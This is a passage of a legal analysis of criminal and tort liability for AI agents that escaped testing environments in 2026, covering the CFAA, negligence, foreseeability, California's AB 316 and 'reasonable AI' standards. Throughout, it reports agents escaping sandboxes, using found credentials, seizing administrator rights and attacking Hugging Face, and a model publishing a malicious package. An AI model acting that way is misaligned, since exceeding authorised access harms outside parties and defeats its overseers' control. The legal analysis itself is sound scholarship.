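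A court would also have to decide who accessed the computers. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, considered this in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a civil case. Perplexity's agent had kept shopping in customers' Amazon accounts after Amazon told the company to stop. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court treated the customer, not Perplexity, as the one who accessed Amazon's computers, and therefore lifted an injunction against Perplexity. The court reached the same conclusion under California's computer-crime statute.

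This helps companies that sell agents to the public, but OpenAI and Anthropic set these tasks themselves and had no customer to whom they could attribute the agents' actions. Ropes & Gray's *In Law360, Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means* (2026) summarises an article suggesting that it may matter whether the user's device or the AI itself contacts the other server. That would also count against the developers, since no customer's device was involved. Even so, nobody had sent OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face, whereas Perplexity's customers had sent their agent to Amazon. The court also urged caution about extending what is mainly an anti-hacking law to new technologies, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

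### Reckless testing and the Morris worm

In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that (a)(5)(B) could apply to a developer because it already contains a recklessness standard. A prosecutor could argue that a company disregards a known risk if it has a very capable model exploit security flaws, disables the safeguards and leaves the model a restricted link to the outside world.

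That may well be reckless. But the official text on govinfo covers a person who "intentionally accesses" a protected computer without authorisation and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage". Recklessness is therefore enough only for the damage, and the access itself must be intentional. Cohen and colleagues quote the access requirement but do not explain who at OpenAI would satisfy it. OpenAI intended its agents to attack computers, but only test targets that it was entitled to attack.

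In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in parts of the Act because it did not want to punish people who accessed someone else's files by mistake. The version in force in 2007, preserved in Legal Information Institute's *18 USC 1030*, required intentional access even for the offence that did not require any fault in causing the damage.

The most useful precedent for Cohen and colleagues is *United States v. Morris* (1991). In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another, to show how poor their security was. He wanted it to spread unnoticed, so he made it check whether each computer already had a copy. An administrator could block the program by making a computer falsely report that it had one, so Morris made the program copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often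 the program would check each computer. Copies accumulated, and machines at universities and military sites across the country slowed down or crashed.

Morris argued that he had never intended any damage. The appeals court upheld his conviction because the statute at the time required intent only for the access.

*Morris* therefore rules out one possible defence, that the program did far more than its author planned. The ruling would apply to a user who sends an agent into a system he has no right to enter, even if he did not expect what it does there. The case does not help a prosecutor when the user did not expect the agent to enter the system at all, because Morris had written his program to get into other people's computers. Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche*, a 2021 case about a software update that allegedly harmed a customer's car, but the manufacturer had sent the update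 on purpose.

The same difficulty affects civil claims under the CFAA. Section 1030(g) allows people to sue for losses caused by a violation, so a claimant must show that a violation occurred. It also expressly rules out claims for negligently designed software.

### The belief that a test was sealed

A developer that believes its agents cannot reach the internet does not intend them to break into a company's systems online. The belief negates the element of intent even if it is unreasonable, just as the joker's belief that the gun was empty does.

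Anthropic has a strong defense against charges that require intent if, as it says, neither it nor Irregular knew about the internet connection. Its July report listed several precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, such as checking every route to the internet before the tests began and monitoring the logs as they ran. Those admissions could hurt Anthropic in a negligence case, but they do little to show intent, because failing to check a connection is different from wanting an agent to use it.

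OpenAI's belief is harder to defend because of what its staff had already seen. Its investigators later traced the agents' first attempt to escape through the package service to 8 May, but that date matters only if someone noticed the attempt at the time. The team that saw forbidden internet access around 26 May could hardly have still believed that the environment was sealed. The staff who handled the alert on 27 June also knew that agents were moving through the research network.

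On the other hand, OpenAI closed the routes it knew about before resuming the tests on 7 July, and the agents then escaped through a different flaw. A jury might accept that the responsible staff thought they had fixed the problem. Even if it did not, it would have evidence only that they took a risk, not that they wanted the agents to attack anyone.

Prosecutors sometimes fill such a gap with **willful blindness**. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court required that the defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A prosecutor might argue that OpenAI was willfully blind because it did not monitor the agents' written reasoning during the tests. However, leaving a monitor off to save trouble, or because nobody thought of it, is not a deliberate step to avoid learning the truth. The staff who answered the alerts also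 did investigate, even if they drew the wrong conclusion in June.

The doctrine also has a limited role in this statute, because it substitutes for knowledge but most of the relevant offences require intent. It may be more useful to the nonprofit suing OpenAI under California law, which requires only knowing access.

Earlier warnings carry much more weight in crimes of recklessness, especially when somebody has died. In *People v. Knoller*, the owner of two huge dogs had been warned about them repeatedly, and they had been out of control or threatened people or other dogs about 30 times. She kept walking them unmuzzled through her apartment building until they killed a neighbour. California's Supreme Court held that she could be guilty of murder only if she knew she was endangering human life, but that she did not have to intend to kill.

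Companies have been harder to convict. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three people died in a fire in a Pinto, arguing that executives knew the fuel tank was dangerous and had put cost ahead of safety. The jury acquitted Ford. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who had been watching a streaming service.

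If an escaped agent had shut down a hospital's computers and a patient had died, a prosecutor could at least consider a homicide charge, based on recklessness, against those who ran the test. Oddly, the same conduct is much harder to prosecute if the agent only steals data.

### When a company is guilty

Because a company has no mind of its own, American courts look to the intent of its employees. Mondaq's article quotes a federal appeals court's 2009 ruling, in a case against tobacco companies, that corporate guilt "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees". Under this rule, a company did not intend the break-in unless one of its employees did.

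A company's knowledge is easier to prove than its intent. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), another appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew, so that a company cannot escape liability by keeping each department ignorant of the others' business. On that approach, OpenAI knew in early July about the message board, the forbidden internet access and the stolen administrator rights, even if no single person knew all three. But combining what innocent employees knew does not establish an intent that none of them had.

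A prosecutor might try to treat the AI agent as an employee and use its purpose instead. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency* that this fails under present law because legal agency is a relationship between two persons, in which one agrees to act for the other and under the other's control. Software cannot agree to anything in the legal sense.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, nevertheless directs the Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against anyone who uses AI to access or damage computers illegally. Cohen and colleagues conclude that companies running agents with fewer safeguards now face legal risks that are only months old. This is misleading if it refers to the law itself, because the order does not expand the CFAA, as Alston & Bird point out. The order makes an investigation more likely but does not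 make a conviction easier to obtain.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to loosen a safeguard, together with the risk assessment behind it, as a defence against a charge of recklessness. Such a record may show that the company took the danger seriously, but it also proves that the company knew about the danger, which is one of the two elements of recklessness.

No prosecutor appears to have brought criminal charges over either developer's incidents by early December 2026. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a civil suit against OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI endangered the public and misled it about how safely it tested its models. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*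 (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the Unfair Competition Law, and wants penalties of $2,500 per violation. The state does not have to prove that anybody intended the attack. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has.

According to the complaint, OpenAI also told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This would help prosecutors prove recklessness if staff knew about many of the incidents before July. But OpenAI and others identified several of the known attacks only after the one on Hugging Face, so OpenAI could not have ignored those attacks as warnings beforehand.

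### Proposals for new offences

British law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) points out that section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to secure unauthorised access. Section 3 covers people who are reckless about impairing a computer, but only if they know their act is unauthorised. As under the CFAA, recklessness about the harm is enough only if the intrusion was deliberate.

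Mishcon de Reya therefore asks whether it should be an offence to recklessly or negligently release a system capable of causing real harm to other people's computers. The firm does not draft such an offence. OpenAI never released its research model, which got out during a test, so an offence meant for such cases would have to cover poor containment as well as release. The legislature would also have to decide whether a developer commits the crime by taking the risk or only if somebody suffers harm. Criminalising the risk itself would treat developers who took the same risk alike, whether or not harm followed, but courts would have to judge safety measures that had never failed.

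Other proposals differ in how much fault they require. Krook would make it an offence to knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards. Users and the people whom agents hire would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers would face strict liability offences for public harm and systemic risks. Mondaq's article suggests that legislatures could lower the mental element of some crimes to negligence, or extend the "responsible corporate officer" rule. Under that rule, an executive can be guilty of a minor offence under the food and drug laws without knowing about the violation.

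Mukherjee and Chang would leave the offences as they are and change how courts use the evidence. "Operational Agency" uses three observable features of an AI system as proxies. Its pursuit of goals stands in for intent, its ability to predict consequences for foresight, and its safety measures for the standard of care. A diagram then shows how the developer, deployer, user and system influenced one another, so that blame can be divided among the humans. The idea has a precedent in Roman law, under which a slave had no legal standing but his master was liable for his business dealings to an extent that depended on what the master had authorised.

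Applying this method to OpenAI, a court would ask why the agents pursued the answers so persistently. Part of the reason may be that training had rewarded some cheating. One agent called its own access "arguably unauthorized", which shows that the system could recognise the problem. Safeguards were missing, so there was little to stop it.

All this is useful evidence of carelessness but weaker evidence of intent. An agent's pursuit of a goal shows what a human wanted only if a human chose the goal, and the agents themselves came up with the idea of raiding Hugging Face. A developer also doesn't know everything that its model can predict. The method would work better against a user who claims that he wanted only market research but gave his agent a list of stolen passwords.

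### The case for requiring intent

People who think serious crimes should require intent can appeal to Hart's picture of criminal law as a choosing system. If mistakes were enough for guilt, a programmer could not be sure of avoiding conviction by choosing not to hack anybody, because she cannot choose never to make a mistake.

American constitutional law supports the same conclusion. Mondaq's article cites decisions under which due process generally forbids imprisoning people "without proof of some form of personal blameworthiness", so being in charge of the wrongdoer is not enough. This is presumably why the article expects prosecutors to turn first to civil statutes, which require a less culpable mental state and usually impose financial penalties. Fining companies raises less of a problem, since a company cannot be imprisoned.

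If negligence in testing were a crime, a developer's lawyers might also advise it not to search its own records for incidents, which is how Anthropic discovered its incidents. But relying on developers to volunteer information has drawbacks too. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public statements and redacted documents.

An offence limited to recklessness would avoid some of these difficulties, because the defendant must have been aware of the danger. It would also treat the two developers differently. Prosecutors could investigate whoever at OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and ask what that person had heard about what happened in May and June. On Anthropic's account, nobody there knew that the machines were online, so its mistake would be a crime only if the legislature chose to punish negligence.

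## The view that ordinary negligence law is enough

Some tort scholars think negligence is nearly all the law needs for AI agents. Unlike most computer crimes, negligence does not require that anyone wanted the harm. A court would look at what the developer, deployer or user did, ask whether a reasonable company or person would have done the same, and ignore what the agent believed or intended. The agent would not need an excuse, because the court would not be judging it. Its mistakes would count only as evidence of how well people had built, tested and supervised it.

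Those people could not rely on excuses either, since tort law accepts very few. But they could argue that they could not have foreseen what the agent would do, which would have much the same effect as an excuse. Strictly speaking, this argument denies an element of negligence. It resembles a plea of mistake, except that the failure to see the danger must have been reasonable as well as honest.

### Judging the developer's care

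In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main tort rule for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which today's AI agents run. He observes that most scholars of AI liability prefer a stricter rule, but that much of their work predates foundation models and concerns narrower systems, such as self-driving cars. The same foundation model can teach programming, negotiate with suppliers and look for security flaws. It can also cause harm before anyone has sold it, as OpenAI's agents did. The duty to take reasonable care applies whether or not a product has been sold or distributed. Product liability, the special regime for defective goods, generally applies only after a company has sold or distributed the product, so it would not cover accidents inside a developer's own research network.

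He also explains why courts should judge the developer and not the model. Suppose a user pretends that she wants to defend against a chemical weapon, and so gets a model to explain how to make one. The model may have checked her story as carefully as a reasonable person would have. But the developer may still have been careless if it had no monitoring system that would have caught her conversation.

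In another of his examples, a user tells one of a company's chatbots things that suggest she is suicidal. A week later she asks a different chatbot from the same company for the heights of tall buildings nearby, and it gives them to her. The second chatbot has no record of the first conversation, so it is hard to call its answer careless. The important question is whether the company, which did have the record, should have acted on it.

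Ramakrishnan thinks an AI agent that pursues goals has intentions in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. But he thinks the developer's liability should depend on the developer's own conduct.

### Benefits that developers do not capture

Ramakrishnan's main argument against stricter rules is that much of the benefit of a foundation model goes to people other than its developer. For example, most people who ask a model about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine want to avoid an overdose, and the developer earns little or nothing extra from helping them. If the developer had to pay whenever somebody used the answer to harm themselves, it would have a strong reason to make the model refuse. Under negligence, the developer pays only if giving the answer was unreasonable, and a court can consider the benefit to other users when deciding that.

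Some economists reply that the developer should pay for all the harm and receive a subsidy for the benefits. Ramakrishnan thinks this would not work, because a developer with a generous grant would still lose money by letting the model answer the question about doses, so it would still make the model refuse. To change that, the government would have to subsidise particular answers in particular circumstances, which would take far more expertise than it is likely to have.

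This is the main argument for preferring negligence to strict liability, and it is a good one about misuse, where the same ability helps most users and harms a few people. It hardly applies to the break-ins of 2026, because the tests could still have gone ahead if someone had checked that a test machine was offline or monitored what the agents wrote, so these precautions would have deprived the public of nothing. A court applying negligence law could recognise this, so the break-ins are not an argument against negligence. Ramakrishnan has other reasons for preferring it, including one about developers that could not afford to pay for a catastrophe.

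### Modest refinements

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) reaches a similar conclusion through economic analysis. He asks which rules would give each party a reason to take precautions worth their cost, and finds that most of the problems AI raises are not new to tort law. He blames much of the belief that AI does not fit tort law on "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that a new technology must need new law.

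In Herbosch's account, a developer has a duty to build a reliable system and to tell customers how to use it reliably. Neither duty requires perfection. Every AI system makes errors, and each further improvement is more expensive than the last, so neither a single error nor a rival's better score proves negligence. A careful developer would weigh how much harm each kind of error does. If a system that reads medical scans raises a false alarm, the patient has to come back for another test, but if it misses a tumour she may die. The developer would therefore accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer tumours. It would also keep records of how the system performs, and have a human check the output where an error could do serious damage. Herbosch adds that a system that can explain its output is more reasonable than one that cannot, because the same amount of checking will catch more errors.

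The deployer's duty comes from its existing role. A doctor who relies on the scan reader must be as careful as any competent doctor, and using AI does not raise the standard. Herbosch would reduce a deployer's claim against the developer if the deployer was well informed about the system but used it carelessly. The patient may not know that the doctor used AI, in which case she could not have protected herself.

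He proposes small refinements. Courts could handle doubts about whether an AI system caused an injury much as they do in medical malpractice, where it is often uncertain whether better treatment would have saved the patient. They could also treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. But he thinks strict liability is probably best for highly complex uses such as autonomous vehicles.

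Herbosch also relies on a premise that is now dated, that AI systems perform specific tasks. It is easy to list what might go wrong with such systems, such as a scan reader missing a tumour or a car hitting a cyclist. It is much harder to do this for an agent that can do most things on a computer. This matters because his confidence that negligence law can cope depends on the harm being foreseeable.

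### Foreseeability at three stages

The claim that nobody could have predicted an agent's behaviour is plausible on its face, because developers do not fully understand how their models reach decisions. Abungu (2026) explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that American courts may consider foreseeability when deciding duty, breach and proximate cause.

The judge decides whether the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, and if the judge finds no duty, the claim fails before a jury hears it. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a guard accidentally caused a package of fireworks to fall and explode, injuring Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. Judge Cardozo, writing for the majority of New York's highest court, held that the railroad owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen a danger to her. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a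 duty of care to people in general, and that foreseeability matters only to how far liability should extend. Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding whether there was a duty, but most states still do, and many of them look closely at the facts of the case.

The jury usually decides whether there was a breach. It asks, without using hindsight, whether the defendant was careful enough given how likely harm was, how serious it might be and what precautions were available. The defendant need not have foreseen the exact injury. Abungu borrows an example of two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally careless because they took the same risk.

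Proximate cause, which the jury also usually decides, limits how far liability extends. The injury must be of the same general kind as the risk that the defendant carelessly created. A claim can fail because the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim was unforeseeable, though courts are sometimes generous about what counts as foreseeable. In a 1938 New York case, a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while the taxi was being removed. The court held that her death was foreseeable.

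### How to describe the harm

Almost any accident looks unforeseeable when described in enough detail, so defendants prefer a narrow description of the harm and claimants prefer a broad one.

Whether the attack was foreseeable depends on how it is described. OpenAI's lawyers could ask whether anyone should have foreseen that agents stuck on a hacking test would escape through a flaw nobody had noticed, guess that Hugging Face had the answers, and enter its servers with credentials they had found online. The answer is surely no. But a claimant's lawyers could ask whether OpenAI should have foreseen that agents it had told to attack computers, with their usual safeguards switched off, might attack one outside the test. That was almost certainly foreseeable, because staff had seen agents reach the internet in May. California's attorney general must have something like the second description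 in mind when he calls the attack foreseeable.

Herbosch would side with the claimant because he reads negligence law as requiring only that the category of harm be foreseeable. But a category can be too broad. If it were enough to foresee that an AI system might do something harmful, the foreseeability requirement would never protect any developer.

A sensible way to choose is to identify the precaution the defendant should have taken and ask whether the case for taking it depends on the missing details. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have raised an alert before the breach. That alert would have been just as useful if the agents had targeted a bank or a hospital, so OpenAI did not need to foresee that they would target Hugging Face. But a claimant who argued that OpenAI should have repaired the second flaw before 7 July would have to show that OpenAI should have known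 about that flaw.

This approach supports the broad description but does not decide the case. A jury would still have to weigh OpenAI's belief that it had fixed the problem against the warnings its staff had received and the low cost of monitoring the agents' reasoning.

Anthropic has a better argument because it says it did not know that its test machines were online, but checking would not have been hard. It had also told its models that everything they encountered was simulated, which made them more likely to mistake a real target for a simulated one. Cases with no obvious category of harm are harder. In Abbott and Sarch's Harvard case, a purchasing program ordered radioactive material, and the deaths may be foreseeable only if the harm is described so broadly that the description would cover almost anything.

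An interaction-based framework proposed in 2026 would have courts consider control, authorization, reliance and deviation as well as foreseeability. In the Hugging Face case, control would count against OpenAI, which ran the machines and could have stopped the tests at any time. OpenAI could argue that it had not authorized the attack and that the agents had deviated from their task. Hugging Face had not relied on the agents for anything. The list helps courts look beyond foreseeability, but its factors can conflict and overlap. For example, the more often agents have deviated from their tasks, the easier it is to foresee that they will do so again.

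### Abungu's reform

Abungu wants to stop developers from winning too early on the ground that their agents are unpredictable. He argues that this unpredictability results from what he calls abstraction choices. An engineer who designs a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but not where the beans come from. AI developers similarly specify a goal and let training find a way to reach it. They prefer designs that perform well to designs that people can understand, and Abungu thinks it would be unfair to let them use the resulting unpredictability as a defence.

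Abungu suggests that developers could use more transparent methods, such as decision trees, while conceding that these are often less accurate. This understates the difficulty, because no decision tree could do what a modern agent does. The alternative would be not to build agents at all, and Abungu says that their risks are inseparable from their benefits. But his argument does not need a transparent alternative, because a developer that knows it cannot predict its agent also knows that it needs other precautions, such as limits on what the agent can access.

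His reform has three parts, and applies only when an autonomous agent causes personal injury and the victim sues the developer:

- Courts should keep the existing rules where they already suit claimants, as in Oregon, where judges in effect presume that harm was foreseeable when they decide on duty.
- Elsewhere, judges should make it easier to establish a duty. Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty but let policy reasons defeat it, and Abungu would accept only extraordinary reasons, such as national security. In states like New York, where judges examine the particular facts, he would have them treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable.
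- Breach and proximate cause should stay as they are, so that a jury can still find that the developer was careful or that the injury was too remote.

He gives the example of a hospital whose AI agent schedules operations and wrongly moves a heart patient down the list. The patient dies. In a state like New York, the developer could argue that nobody could have anticipated how the agent's planning would interact with the hospital's data, and might win without a trial. Under Abungu's rule, the family would get past that stage but would still have to prove that the developer was careless.

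Other scholars have objected that holding people liable for harm they could not foresee is pointless, because they could not have taken precautions against it. Abungu answers that his rule would not impose such liability, because foreseeability would still matter to breach and proximate cause.

A more serious difficulty is that Ramakrishnan wants judges to keep the power that Abungu would restrict. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), which he cites, California's Supreme Court held that employers owe no duty to prevent workers from infecting their families with Covid, largely because of the burden such a duty would place on the community. Ramakrishnan thinks judges may need to dismiss many claims about misuse similarly, so that fear of being sued does not make models less useful. Abungu's category includes misuse, but it might be better to confine his rule to misalignment and malfunction,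 where the agent does something its user did not want and the argument about lost benefits is weaker.

### Break-ins that injure nobody

Even with Abungu's reform, negligence law might not help Hugging Face. As far as is known, the intrusion injured nobody, and American courts generally do not recognise a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared an inaccurate audit of a client's books. A lender relied on it and lost money, but could not recover in negligence because it had no special relationship with the accountants.

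Ramakrishnan calls the result for AI a "remedial black hole". He imagines that he is a famous trader whose parrot escapes and starts saying clever things about the stock market. Somebody who buys shares on the parrot's advice and loses money cannot sue him, even if he should have foreseen the loss. Existing negligence law would treat an AI agent that defrauds people the same way it treats the parrot, although most people would see a great difference between them.

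In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, which is close to what happened in July 2026, a model repeatedly gets into a company's database. It damages nothing, but the company has to spend a lot of money understanding the threat and protecting itself. As he reads present law, the company has no claim in tort. If he is right, OpenAI might defeat a negligence claim for such costs without showing that it was careful or that the attack was unforeseeable. Ordinary negligence law as it stands is therefore probably not enough for the break-ins of 2026.

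Ramakrishnan proposes a new duty to take care not to create and release agents that do what would be an intentional tort or a crime if a human did it. For the database, a court would borrow from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He points out that many developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour. He also relies on *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank for negligently supervising an employee who had committed fraud, even though the loss was purely financial. A developer is closer to its agent than the bank was to its employee, because the developer made the agent.

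Judges may hesitate to go this far. The Act excludes claims for negligently designed software. That does not stop a state court from creating its own duty, but the court would be giving victims a remedy that Congress chose not to provide.

The new duty could also bring back the questions about the machine's mind that negligence was supposed to avoid. Anthropic could argue that a person who honestly believed everything was simulated would not be guilty of hacking. If that argument succeeded, Anthropic would escape the duty because of a mistake it had caused. When Ramakrishnan discusses fraud, he avoids this problem by imagining a human with the required state of mind. Courts would need to do the same for hacking and ask only whether the agent's outward conduct was of a criminal kind.

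Ramakrishnan's second reform would let a claimant put her case to a jury without any further evidence that the developer was careless if the agent has clearly malfunctioned. Courts already allow this for some accidents that do not normally happen without negligence, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). One sign of a malfunction would be conduct that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a human did it. A bolder version would require the developer to prove that it had taken care.

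The reform would help claimants who cannot find an expert witness, since many people who understand these models have worked for the developers or depend on them for access. It would matter less in a case against OpenAI, because OpenAI has published so much about its own warnings. Under either version, the developer could still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, but under the bolder version it would have to convince the jury of this.

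Ramakrishnan wants regulation as well as negligence law to govern AI development. He worries that the threat of being sued gives developers a reason not to look for harm they may have caused.

### California's AB 316

A California statute bars one version of the developer's argument. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

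The wording covers developers, deployers and users. OpenAI and Anthropic each developed their own models and used them in the tests. It is less clear whether the wording covers Irregular, the firm that built Anthropic's exercises, because that would depend on whether setting up a test for someone else's model counts as using it. The statute concerns civil claims, so it does not affect a prosecution.

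AB 316 still lets a defendant present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that other people or companies were partly at fault. The claimant must still prove everything that negligence normally requires. OpenAI can therefore argue that it could not have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face. AB 316 also does not help LASST, the nonprofit suing OpenAI, to prove that the company knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers.

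AB 316 therefore mostly leaves defendants with the excuses they already had. "The AI did it by itself" was never a recognised defence to negligence, and defendants can usually still offer the facts behind it as evidence that the harm was unforeseeable. But the statute may have some practical effect, because tort law sometimes treats a third party's unexpected act as breaking the link between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. A developer might have argued that its agent was such a third party, and AB 316 should prevent that. A jury dividing the blame could assign a share to a careless user, but presumably not to the agent.

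No court appears to have applied AB 316 as of early December 2026. LASST's suit may give a court the first chance to decide how to distinguish an argument about autonomy from one about foreseeability.

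## The view that the machine's own conduct should be judged

A negligence claim fails if everybody behind an AI agent was reasonably careful, however badly the agent behaved. Several scholars would therefore judge the agent's conduct directly, by asking whether it did what a reasonable actor in its place would have done. If it did not, a company would have to pay, even if it proved that it had trained and tested the agent well. This resembles an employer's vicarious liability for its employees.

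Under such a rule, the company could no longer defend itself by arguing that it could not have foreseen what its agent would do. But it could argue that the agent's mistake was reasonable. How much this would help depends on whether the court compares the agent with a careful person, with other computers, or with all the people and machines doing the same job.

### Judging conduct without a mind

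A patient may get the same wrong diagnosis from a doctor or from a medical algorithm. The legal scholar Karni Chagal-Feferkorn points out that tort law applies different rules to the two cases, because it has traditionally treated algorithms as tools. She proposes a "reasonable algorithm" standard, similar to the reasonable person and reasonable professional standards.

Abbott (2018), who later wrote with Sarch about punishing AI, objected to the same difference in *The Reasonable Computer* because of its effect on safety. In his view, American suppliers are probably strictly liable when their machines injure someone, whereas people are usually liable only for carelessness. A company that replaces a human driver with a safer machine may therefore increase its liability.

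A court can apply a test of reasonableness without deciding whether the machine has a mind. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, compares this with contract law. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who claimed he had been joking when he agreed to sell his farm had to go through with the sale because the buyer could reasonably take him at his word. Abbott similarly thinks an accident victim has no reason to care what a computer was "thinking".

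Abbott would apply his test to any system that decides for itself how to carry out a task a person could reasonably do. This covers a driverless taxi's driving software but not its engine, whose work a person could not do. Today's AI agents easily meet the definition. Chagal-Feferkorn (2019), in *Am I an Algorithm or a Product?*, is wary of using autonomy as the dividing line because the word has many meanings.

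Proving what an agent did may be easier than proving what a person did. Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, argues that courts can keep the conventional rules of fault and apply them more simply by letting "the robot speak for itself". Investigators can read an agent's records and, as Anthropic did, restart it from an earlier point. But Anthropic's research model behaved differently in most of its restarted runs, so a court that looked only at what an agent did on one occasion might be judging a chance result.

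### A reasonable human being

Rane, who writes mainly for AI researchers, treats reasonable human behaviour as the minimum people should expect of an AI system doing a human job. This is a higher standard than average behaviour, since an average driver may occasionally text at the wheel but a reasonable driver would not.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses a better-than-average human as its standard. It requires the government to set safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". But these principles are for deciding which vehicles may drive themselves, not whether a particular crash was negligent.

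Claude Mythos 5 would fairly clearly fail the human standard for publishing the malicious package, since Anthropic itself thought a human participant would probably have seen that the situation was no longer just an exercise. Anthropic would therefore have to compensate the affected companies for any loss the law recognises, even if it had taken reasonable care itself.

But Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, and a court would have to decide whether to assume the imaginary human had been told the same thing. If it did, Anthropic's error would make the model's conduct look more reasonable. Victims would still need the right to sue Anthropic for its own carelessness, because otherwise a company could reduce its liability by misinforming its agents.

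Rane accepts that human behaviour is not always the right target. People value programs that play Go or predict protein structures because they find solutions that no human would, and she sees little threat in them as long as they stay within their task. Ideas of what is reasonable also vary from place to place. An American laboratory might build a system to spot poachers near an African wildlife park without considering that local farmers often have to shoot predators that attack their livestock.

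### A reasonable computer

Under Abbott's proposal, a supplier remains strictly liable unless it proves that its system is safer on average than a reasonable person. If it proves this, a court judges it in negligence instead. The court compares what the system did in the accident with what a reasonable person would have done, and ignores how well the supplier designed the system. The supplier pays if the system's conduct was unreasonable.

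Abbott also considers letting a supplier qualify by showing that it had honestly believed its system was safe. Suppose Tesla predicted that its cars would cause one death every 200 million miles, but they caused one every 50 million. Under this more lenient rule, Tesla would keep the benefit of negligence law unless the victims could prove that it knew or should have known its prediction was wrong, or that it had failed to monitor its cars. Abbott rejects this rule because it would weaken the supplier's incentive to monitor its products properly. Under his proposal, an honest mistake about average safety would not help the company.

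The second stage begins when computers are safer than people and practical to use. Courts would then judge human defendants by what a computer would have done. Abbott imagines a child running into the road 150 feet ahead of a car travelling at 40 miles an hour. If a self-driving version of the car would have stopped in about 100 feet, a human driver who hit the child would be liable, even if no human could have stopped in time. Exceptions would apply if no computer was available, if one was too expensive, or if there was another overriding reason to use a human, such as a legal requirement.

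Tort law already treats some people this way. In *Roberts v. Ring* (1919), a 77-year-old driver with poor sight and hearing was liable for running over a boy because a reasonable driver could have stopped. The judge and scholar Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1881 that if a man is "born hasty and awkward", his slips trouble his neighbours as much as if they came from neglect. Abbott argues that everybody is hasty and awkward compared with a good enough computer.

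Oxford Law Blogs' *From Optional to Obligatory* (2024) argues instead that under English law a better statistical record is not enough to create a duty to use an AI device or follow its results. Strictly speaking, Abbott does not propose such a duty. He would not ask whether a driver should have let the computer drive, because a computer might be ten times safer in general but only half as safe on ice, and a driver who skidded on ice should not be liable merely for having driven. But under his rule a doctor who missed a tumour that an available AI system would have found could be liable, so the rule would often have much the same practical effect as a duty to use AI.

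At the third stage, courts would compare computers with one another. A court might judge a self-driving Audi by the stopping distances of self-driving Volvos. Abbott leaves open whether the standard should be the customary, the average or the safest technology. The choice would matter a great deal for AI agents. Claude Mythos 5 looks bad beside two later models that did better in Anthropic's simulated exercise. But those models still did serious harm in about three runs out of ten, and nobody would call a human security tester careful if they did serious harm that often.

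American courts have long recognised that a whole industry can be careless. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios that would have warned of a storm, although most tugs had none. A standard that compares a computer with other computers therefore needs a minimum set independently of them, at least while all the computers are unreliable. *How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?* (Chagal-Feferkorn, 2021) takes a middle course, with a standard for algorithms that allows for how their decisions differ from human ones.

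### Diamantis's combined rate

Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, thinks that judging AI systems against people is too lenient, because AI should do better than people at many tasks. But many fields have too few AI systems to compare with one another. He would therefore compare each system with all the humans and AI systems engaged in the same type of conduct. Under his test, a system is negligent if it causes injuries more often than this combined group does.

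Suppose human drivers and two driverless fleets share a region's roads. For simplicity, assume that each crash injures someone and that the vehicle counted in the table caused it.

| Driver | Crashes per million miles | Miles at first | Crashes at first | Miles later | Crashes later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.0 | 90 million | 90 | 20 million | 20 |
| Fleet A | 0.5 | 10 million | 5 | 80 million | 40 |
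| Fleet B | 0.8 | 10 million | 8 | 10 million | 8 |
| Everyone | | 110 million | 103 | 110 million | 68 |

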